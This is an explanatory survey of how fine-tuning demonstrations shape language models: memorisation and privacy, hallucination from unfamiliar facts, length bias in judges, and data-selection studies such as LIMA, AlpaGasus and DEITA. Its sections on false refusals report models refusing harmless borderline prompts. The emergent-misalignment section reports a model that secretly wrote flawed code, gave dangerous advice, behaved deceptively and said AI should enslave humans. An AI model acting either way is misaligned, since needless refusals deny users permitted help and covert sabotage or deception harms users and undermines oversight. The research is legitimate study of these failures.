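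Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. The model trained on every name for the same number of epochs, so this finding doesn't show that extra epochs are harmless.

Developers can also limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, which caps each example's influence on the model and adds random noise to the updates. On the hospital summaries, it cut one measure of leakage by more than 60%, but training became unstable and results varied widely between runs.

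### Who reads the prompts, and what the law requires

Annotators can see personal data even if it never reaches the model. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include where they live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

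OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter before contractors see them, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It instructs contractors to escalate any they find, though they have already read the details by then. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The contractors in Cox's report were rating replies, not writing demonstrations, but anyone who writes a reply to a real prompt also has to read the prompt.

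The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so removing a username doesn't by itself exempt a conversation. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data is responsible for informing users. OpenAI therefore probably can't rely on its contractors' employers to tell users who reads their chats.

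The law can also apply to the finished model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting that data back out, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary use. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

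## What does a model pick up from errors, style and refusals in its demonstrations?

A fine-tuned model can repeat a phone number from its demonstrations, but it mostly learns general habits about how readily to answer, how long a reply should be and when to refuse. These habits can cause problems even when every demonstration passes review. Training on a true answer can make a model less accurate if the base model hadn't already learned the fact. Graders can prefer long, tidy replies that are no more correct, and a model trained on refusals can start refusing harmless requests. In one study of school maths, wrong answers did little lasting harm because later training repaired the damage, but flawed examples on a narrow subject have also changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

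### Why a true answer can lead to false ones

Suppose a user asks who designed a small town's library, and the annotator, who grew up there, gives the right name. If the base model picked up that name in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to answer such questions from what it has learned. If it didn't, the right name is no more predictable to the model than any other architect's. Training can then lower the loss by making the model memorise this one fact, or by making it more likely to answer any question about an architect with a plausible name.

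A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For some time, researchers conjectured that demonstrations containing facts new to the model encourage hallucination. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, discussed the idea in a 2023 talk. This possibility makes demonstrations harder to check, because a fact-checker would approve the answer about the library, but the same answer could help one base model and mislead another. Tasks such as summarising an article mostly avoid the problem because the prompt supplies the facts.

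### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions built from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first tested which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set, or 170 per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

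The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had memorised them all, and accuracy was lower the more of them the dataset contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce from the training data, divided by the size of the dataset, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. By this formula, when half the dataset is unknown facts, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured drop for that mix was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

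The researchers also trained on one kind of fact at a time:

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Model always gave the right answer first | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model sometimes gave the right answer first | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right answer appeared only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% |

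After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model got 56% of the easiest test questions right, down from 96% at the best stopping point. The base model had answered these questions correctly every time. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that the training data didn't cover, though by less.

Facts that the model got right only some of the time made better training data than the easiest facts, apparently because they trained it to retrieve information it had learned less firmly. A developer who filtered out every uncertain fact would lose this benefit.

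Stopping training early is the obvious remedy, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that a dataset with many tasks may have no single best stopping point. Developers who repeat a small set for many epochs should be especially careful about the facts in it. Gekhman and colleagues say Meta's Llama 3 team took a similar approach by keeping its instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

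The study covers one model and answers of a few words. A long reply may mix sentences that are familiar to the model with ones that aren't, which makes filtering much harder.

### Where to put "I don't know"

Instead of removing unknown facts, developers can change the answers. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered. It got only about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. It made far fewer false statements, but it also withheld some answers it would have got right.

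This works only if the "I don't know" replies are paired with questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions, and another to say it to the same number of questions chosen regardless of familiarity. Only the first model said it more often as test questions became less familiar.

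They argue that a model can't learn to predict the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can learn what answers to such questions tend to look like, and it guesses accordingly. In a multiple-choice experiment, they made half the answers to unfamiliar training questions B and half C, and spread the answers to familiar ones evenly over A to D. On the unfamiliar questions, guessing B and C with equal probability gives an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for guessing all four letters equally, so training should favour the B-or-C guess. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions did move towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

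The same tendency affects long replies. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, a model fine-tuned on plot summaries described a yellow, furry dog living with a boy called Jimmy. It had learned that a summary includes characters and a setting, so it made them up. Writing replies limited to facts that a particular model has already learned would be expensive, so Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave low scores to unfamiliar claims. The share of true facts rose from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The new model described *Sam and Friends* only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

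### How new facts damage old ones

A habit of guessing explains why a model invents answers to unfamiliar questions, but it may not explain why the model loses facts it once had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts interfere with old ones about similarly named subjects.

They first repeated the earlier result on newer models. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when they trained it on known facts only.

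Then they taught the model to match made-up places to countries. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned every match in both cases. With a million new places, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes cut it by no more than 4. Partly scrambled names fell in between. With 10,000 places, the loss grew from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like real ones. If the model were simply picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, codes and realistic names should have done similar harm.

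This is good evidence that guessing isn't the main cause of forgetting, at least for invented places. It doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied what a model does when it never learned the answer. A model could forget Milan's country because of interference and still make up an architect because it has learned to guess.

Interference can be reduced without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then penalized the model in later training whenever its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When new facts aren't needed, a simpler option is to update only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. The model then learned almost no new facts but still learned to answer questions.

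The effect was smaller on ordinary instructions. After SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, accuracy on a set of factual questions was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% for the base model. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 85.2%, and the model also did slightly better on AlpacaEval. Typical instruction data therefore does cause forgetting, but probably only a modest amount.

### When reinforcement learning repairs bad demonstrations

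Facts the model doesn't know are a problem in demonstrations even when they are true, and plain mistakes are worse after SFT alone. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, took worked solutions to school maths problems and planted the kinds of error that a model makes, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A program carried each error through the later steps. They varied the error, its position, the share of bad solutions and whether the final answer was also wrong, which gave 361 datasets, including one without errors.

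OLMo-2-1B, a small open base model, averaged 13.8% accuracy after training on solutions that all contained an error, against 43.6% after training on correct solutions. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Correct working followed by a wrong final answer lowered accuracy the most, and wrong working followed by the right answer lowered it the least. Errors in the first step lowered accuracy more than errors in the last.

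The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model made eight attempts at each problem and a program checked the final answers. Accuracy rose to about 60% however bad the demonstrations had been. The model trained on the worst dataset finished less than two points behind the one trained on the correct dataset.

Without any demonstrations, reinforcement learning reached only 35%. It reached 69.3% with eight tiny examples that had the right layout but each contained a nonsensical sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.7% after thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the layout and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning. They suspect that long training on detailed solutions made it harder for the model to find better methods.

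Part of the gain from demonstrations may come from learning the required answer format, because the scoring program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker. When each model had 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 80%, and the others were less than 10 points ahead.

The study used one one-billion-parameter model and one set of school problems, so larger models and harder tasks may behave differently. The reinforcement learning also used the correct answers to about 7,500 problems, which supplied information the bad demonstrations lacked. A developer has no such answer key for a misleading summary or poor advice about a tenancy. The result supports checking worked steps less when a program can check the outcome later, but it gives no reason to accept wrong facts elsewhere.

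### Copying the style of a better answer

Models easily learn layout in other subjects too, and it can hide a lack of substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's replies, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

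Training on ChatGPT's replies did not, however, raise the models' scores on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Some of the drop may have come from giving chatty replies on a test that expects short answers. But the models didn't improve on coding or general knowledge either, even with far more training data.

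They did become more like ChatGPT in style. The last column below compares two separate replies from ChatGPT to the same prompt, which shows roughly how close a perfect imitator could get:

| Feature | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
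| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, most of it correct. The imitation model's answer had the same structure but was completely wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling the two answers apart.

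ChatGPT wrote these replies, but the loss doesn't depend on who the author is, so polished demonstrations from human experts could have the same effect on a weak base model. Training on general conversations did not give the model general knowledge, but training that closely matched the test did help. The same LLaMA model scored 27% on Natural Questions after training on 6,000 short factual questions with answers from ChatGPT.

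### Choosing the longest replies

If graders reward a style, a dataset can look better just because it produces that style. Length is the simplest case. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat one trained on LIMA's carefully chosen data in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. Another model had rated most of these long replies a middling 3.5 out of 5 for quality.

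Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used the same rule and found that a model trained on 1,000 long Alpaca replies beat one trained on the whole set by 68% to 20%. The rule also worked on Databricks' Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written replies. A model trained on the 1,000 longest won more comparisons than it lost against one trained on the full set, while a model trained on the 1,000 that ChatGPT rated highest lost more than it won.

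Long demonstrations make a model write long replies, and judges tend to prefer long replies. A dataset of long demonstrations can therefore appear to be of high quality even if the judges are only rewarding length.

Both studies checked for this. Zhao and colleagues forced the competing models to write replies of similar length, and their own model still won. They also collected 425 judgements from people told to ignore length, and the model trained on long replies won 71% of them against one trained on all of Alpaca. Shen read 50 of the wins and found only four in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse reply for its detail. In 33 of the 50, both replies did what the user asked about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made it more helpful.

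These checks make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole result, but they don't show how much of it length bias explains. The human comparison was with Alpaca, whose replies are short, not with LIMA. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the model trained on long replies wrote about a third more than the LIMA one. On MT-Bench, the two scored almost the same, at 3.96 and 3.95. Shen also asked GPT-4 to ignore length and got the same verdict 94% of the time. That could mean that length had little influence on the verdicts, or that the instruction to ignore it had little effect.

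Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks, removing most classification and short factual questions. In Shen's set of long Alpaca replies, 70% of the instructions were built around "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". Since generating text was also the most common use among InstructGPT's customers, some of the gain could come from a better match to what people ask for. A developer who wants a model to answer briefly when that is enough would need to put back some of the short-answer examples.

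### Scoring replies as if they were the same length

The judge's bias can be large, as results from AlpacaEval show. This benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against itself, changing only how much detail the prompt asked for. With its usual prompt the baseline scores 50% by definition, but it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

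They responded by estimating how much of each win came from length. In simplified notation, they modelled the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's reply as

$$p = \sigma\!\left(a + b\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + c_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the typical spread of such differences. The last term, $c_x$, allows for some instructions being harder than others. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so an extra paragraph counts for less when a reply is already very long. After fitting the formula to the judge's past decisions, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

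Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so $a$ and $c_x$ are zero, but its replies are longer by one typical spread. If $b = 0.8$, the judge prefers it with probability $\sigma(0.8 \times 0.76) \approx 0.65$. Without the length term, the probability is 0.5.

This correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's model ranking, which is based on people's votes on pairs of anonymous replies, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

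If a longer reply is better because it contains a step the user needs, the correction may remove some credit the model deserves. It also doesn't adjust for other features that can sway a judge, such as lists or a confident tone. Chatbot Arena voters may also favor these features, so a close match with their ranking doesn't prove that the scores measure accuracy. For comparing datasets, though, the correction is clearly better than raw win rates, which both studies of long replies relied on.

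### How many refusals a model needs

Refusing is also partly a matter of style, and a model can learn it from few examples. The 1,000 demonstrations in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) included 13 harmful or offensive prompts, with replies that declined some or all of the request and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, the trained model responded safely to 80% of them.

The model did worse on the ten of the 30 prompts that had malicious intent, handling six of them safely. With only ten prompts, the true rate of safe responses could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The model sometimes refused outright, for instance when a user asked for a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is hard to say how much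 those examples contributed.

Gudibande and colleagues saw something similar without writing any refusals. Their imitation models produced less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's replies, because they also learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training data, made LLaMA models substantially safer with little loss of general ability. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

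### False refusals

If every demonstration that mentions killing ends in a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing whenever the word "kill" appears, and it may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. To learn to tell harmful uses of the word from harmless ones, it also needs demonstrations in which the word appears and the assistant helps.

Touvron and colleagues measured false refusals while developing Llama 2, adding safety data while keeping the amount of helpfulness data fixed. On ordinary prompts, the false refusal rate stayed at or below 0.05%. It rose from 15% to 27% on a set of borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as requests for Christmas crack and a "bomb drink". Meta describes the experiment as a test of the safety data in its reinforcement learning stage, so the figures don't isolate the effect of written demonstrations.

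The gap between 0.05% and 27% shows why the choice of test matters. A developer who looked only at everyday requests would have seen almost no harm from adding safety data. An average across users would also miss that the harm falls more heavily on people who regularly send borderline prompts, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder.

Later work suggests that the trade-off isn't limited to Llama 2. In *OR-Bench*, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested models from several developers on a large collection of harmless prompts that seem harmful. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

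### Why refusals can wear off

Later fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training, sometimes even when the new data are harmless. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical explanation. They split the change in a model's behaviour into a push from the new data and a "rebound", which tends to reverse whatever earlier training achieved. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound is

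$$R = -p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe reply, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe and unsafe replies. A negative value pushes the model back towards unsafe replies.

The squares make the rebound stronger when replies are alike. Suppose 90% of replies are safe, and unsafe replies have ten equally likely opening tokens, so the squares of those tokens' probabilities add up to 0.1. If every safe reply opens with the same token, $R = -0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If safe replies also have ten equally likely openings, $R = -0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about a tenth as strong. These numbers are only illustrative, because the full theory also accounts for how training on one prompt affects replies to another. In controlled experiments, Huang and colleagues found patterns consistent with a stronger rebound after training on less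 varied data. This is a reason to vary the wording of refusals, although they didn't test that advice directly.

The earlier training still affects a model after it seems to have worn off. When the researchers trained a model on safety data again, it became safe faster than it had the first time.

### Emergent misalignment

The effects of flawed demonstrations described so far stayed fairly close to the subject of the demonstrations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a much wider effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI assistant, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics, people or AI.

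The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. On questions the researchers selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so the model did not behave this way in general.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for flawed code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data didn't become broadly misaligned, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. One plausible explanation is that secretly giving a user unsafe code fits a malicious assistant better than a helpful one, and training made that whole character more likely.

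This differs from Misra and colleagues' bad arithmetic, which looked like honest error, though they measured only maths and wouldn't have noticed a wider change. The insecure-code experiment also started from a finished assistant, so it doesn't show how a few insecure programs among thousands of good demonstrations would affect a base model. It does show that a reviewer can't judge a reply by its subject alone, since the harm may appear in replies on quite different subjects.

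Screening the data for toxic or violent language isn't a complete answer either, because code with a hidden security flaw needn't contain any.

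## What is the evidence that a few good examples beat many poor ones?

If demonstrations mainly teach a model habits, a small set of careful examples might teach them as well as a large set, and would be much easier to check. In 2023, a team led by Meta tested this idea with LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. People judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts. Other researchers have since discarded more than 80% of a dataset and trained a better chat model on the rest. These experiments are good evidence that poor examples do harm, but much weaker evidence that a developer with good examples should stop collecting more.

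### How LIMA's examples were chosen

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format and style. If so, a small dataset should be enough, as long as the prompts vary widely and the replies all sound like the same helpful assistant.

Three-quarters of the examples came from websites. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers chose highly rated questions and took the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A program then dropped answers under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. From wikiHow, which publishes how-to articles, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the reply. The most popular posts on Reddit are often jokes, so they hand-picked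 150 stories and poems from a Reddit creative writing forum.

The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and replies themselves. Many of these replies acknowledge the question before answering it, because that format had worked better in early trials. The last 50 examples came from a collection of language-processing tasks.

The dataset was small, but its sources had already been heavily filtered. Stack Exchange users had voted on the answers, and wikiHow's moderators had reviewed more than 240,000 articles. A developer who commissions demonstrations from scratch has to pay for that filtering.

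Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on this set for 15 epochs. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-back examples rose while the replies got better, so they ignored the loss and picked a version by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

### The comparison on 300 prompts

In the main test, crowdworkers saw a prompt with two replies, one from LIMA and one from another model, and chose the better reply or said neither was better. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. With 300 prompts, chance could shift each figure by five or six points.

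These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 was strictly better 57% of the time. The result against DaVinci003 is more impressive, since OpenAI had given that model an extra stage of training. But the commercial models were also built on different base models, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the demonstrations.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same LLaMA base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA. The two datasets differed in several ways at once, however, because Alpaca's replies were written by a model and were mostly short. Zhao and colleagues later got better results from 1,000 long Alpaca replies than from LIMA's data, so model-written replies were not a handicap in themselves.

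The test also resembled the training data. One group of the researchers wrote prompts for training and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts (the rest came from Reddit), but the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's replies closely and rated 25 as excellent and 6 as failures. Of those 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. On 20 prompts with no such example, 9 replies were excellent and 4 were failures, which is slightly worse, though 20 prompts are too few to measure the difference.

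### Quality, variety and number, one at a time

Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor and keep the rest fixed, to find out what made the small set work. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and at least 2,000 examples, because training a model of that size on 1,000 examples was less stable. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of quality, LIMA compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. The model trained on filtered answers scored about 0.5 points higher. But the filter selected for length and an impersonal style as well as for votes, and the grading instructions reserved the top score of 6 for replies that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Some of the difference may therefore be due to layout.

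To test the effect of variety, Zhou and colleagues compared training on Stack Exchange with training on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. This result is harder to attribute to style, because wikiHow's replies are more than three times as long and full of headings and steps. The researchers note that the two sites also differ in other ways.

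To test the effect of quantity, LIMA trained a small model on larger and larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers. The helpfulness score stayed roughly flat as the number of examples grew 16-fold. This is LIMA's most direct evidence against collecting more data, since only the number of examples changed. However, the test covered only one source of examples and one small model, and it used a single helpfulness grade that would hardly register an improvement in, say, mathematics.

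Adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 training examples made the model much better at conversation. None of the original examples had more than one turn. In ten live conversations, 15 of the model's 42 replies failed, and six of the ten conversations went wrong within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on the larger set. After that, 1 reply in 46 failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%.

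Similarly, LIMA was unreliable when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. After the researchers added six training examples with such prompts, it could write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught a model to converse from scratch, so these results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well. They also show that 1,000 excellent examples left an obvious gap, which closed only when the researchers added the missing kind of data.

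### LIMA was not small in text

LIMA's fame rests on the number 1,000, but a model learns from every token of a reply. Multiplying the number of examples from each source by their average length gives the total:

| Source | Examples | Average reply, in tokens | Total reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 362,200 |
| Stack Exchange, non-science | 200 | 530 | 106,000 |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 104,600 |
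| The researchers | 200 | 334 | 66,800 |
| Reddit creative writing | 150 | 274 | 41,100 |
| Language-processing tasks | 50 | 92 | 4,600 |
| All | 1,000 | 685 | 685,300 |

Over half of the reply text came from 200 wikiHow articles.

OpenAI published the same kind of averages for InstructGPT. Its 12,845 replies to annotators' prompts averaged 38 tokens, and its 1,533 replies to customers' prompts averaged 88:

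$$12{,}845 \times 38 + 1{,}533 \times 88 \approx 623{,}000$$

InstructGPT thus had 14 times as many demonstrations as LIMA but slightly less reply text. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently, Zhou and colleagues cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, and OpenAI's figure includes the demonstrations it held back for validation. Without those, OpenAI's total would be closer to 555,000 tokens.

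Even so, the two datasets held similar amounts of writing. Commissioning LIMA's replies would have meant paying for roughly half a million words. LIMA is evidence that a model can do well with few different prompts, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can do well with a small amount of text.

### Llama 2 and the missing comparison

Meta's Llama 2 team reached a similar view the same year. It began SFT with public instruction data, but found that much of the data lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. The team set aside millions of these examples and used a much smaller number from Meta's own paid annotators. Meta reports that results "notably improved". The team decided that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough and stopped collecting them at 27,540.

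Like Apple, Meta published no figures to support its claim. It gave no scores for a model trained on the millions of examples it discarded, or for models trained on 5,000, 15,000 and 27,540 of its own examples. The new examples also suited a chat assistant better, so the improvement could have come from their relevance as much as from the care taken in producing them.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations and moved its annotators on to preference data, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons. Another thousand demonstrations might still have helped, but Meta presumably thought that an hour spent comparing replies improved the model more than an hour spent writing them.

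### AlpaGasus: asking ChatGPT to grade the data

Choosing 1,000 examples by hand is slow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to choose examples instead. They asked it to rate, from 0 to 5, the accuracy of the reply in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, then fine-tuned LLaMA models on them with the same settings as the original Alpaca.

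Some of the examples they removed were plainly worthless. In one, the instruction is to design a company logo and the reply is a placeholder for "no output". In another, the task is to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the reply is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

GPT-4 compared the new model's replies with the original's on four sets of test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the new model won on all four. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so training on fewer examples doesn't explain the gain by itself. Three people then compared replies from the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

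Filtering had drawbacks that these comparisons mostly did not show. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model trained on the full dataset scored higher at both model sizes (40.9% against 38.8% for the smaller size). The model trained on filtered data led on three other benchmarks, but each time by less than one point. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of examples overall, and coding was among the skills that did not improve.

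ChatGPT's ratings were also rather erratic. When Chen and colleagues applied the filter to Dolly, ChatGPT gave a 5 to the answer "George Washington" for the name of the first US president. It gave only a 4 to a correct one-sentence definition of a bicameral legislature, because the definition could have been more detailed. A cut-off of 4.5 would therefore exclude the definition.

### DEITA: scoring difficulty, quality and variety

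Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built a more elaborate selection method called DEITA:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times to make it more complex, then scores the six versions side by side. (When it sees examples singly, it tends to give most of them similar scores.)
2. The researchers train a small model to predict these complexity scores. They train another to predict the quality of replies, using replies that ChatGPT has improved in five rounds.
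3. The small models score every example in a large pool. For each turn, the software multiplies complexity by quality, and it adds up the turns to score a conversation.
4. The software works down the list from the highest score. It keeps an example only if its embedding is different enough from those already chosen, and stops when the dataset reaches the planned size.

A single exchange that scores 5 for complexity and 4 for quality gets 20 points. A three-turn chat that scores only 3 for each on every turn gets 9 points per turn, or 27 in total, and so ranks higher. The method therefore favours long conversations. This may help on MT-Bench, the main test that Liu and colleagues used, because its questions have several turns.

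A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 3,000 examples chosen by DEITA did as well as one trained on the whole pool of about 300,000. As the researchers selected more examples, scores rose at first and then fell. DEITA takes the best-rated examples first, so each larger selection also had a lower average rating. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether scores fell because of the extra data or the lower ratings.

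More revealing is what happened with pools of different quality. The stronger pool held conversations with ChatGPT and similar data. The weaker one combined Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. These are MT-Bench scores, out of ten, for models trained on 6,000 examples from each:

| Selection rule | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest replies | 5.94 | 5.65 |
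| Highest predicted quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Selecting for quality raised scores by 0.74 points in the weaker pool and 0.35 in the stronger, as one would expect if most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad examples. The best selection from the weaker pool still scored lower than a random selection from the stronger one. In the weaker pool, choosing the longest replies worked almost exactly as well as using the trained quality scorer.

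AlpaGasus's method did worse than random choice in both pools, scoring 5.61 and 4.44, although Liu and colleagues could afford to have ChatGPT grade only 50,000 examples from each. One likely reason is that short factual answers most easily get perfect marks for accuracy, so a dataset of top-scoring examples may contain few long replies.

The same 13-billion-parameter model scored just 4.29 when trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples, far below its score with 6,000 random examples from the stronger pool. The test is multi-turn, which puts LIMA at a disadvantage because its examples contain no conversations. Still, a small hand-picked set did much worse here than a larger random one.

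### Newer measures of a useful example

Researchers have since proposed many other scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* rates an example by how much it helps a model with other examples, before any training takes place. The score starts from perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. The difficulty of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

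$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

If a reply has a perplexity of 10 by itself and 6 after its prompt, its difficulty is 0.6. The researchers then put a candidate example before the prompt, as a worked example. If the perplexity falls to 5, the difficulty falls to 0.5, so the candidate has an influence of 0.1. They repeat this for several related but varied prompts and average the results, giving more weight to less similar prompts.

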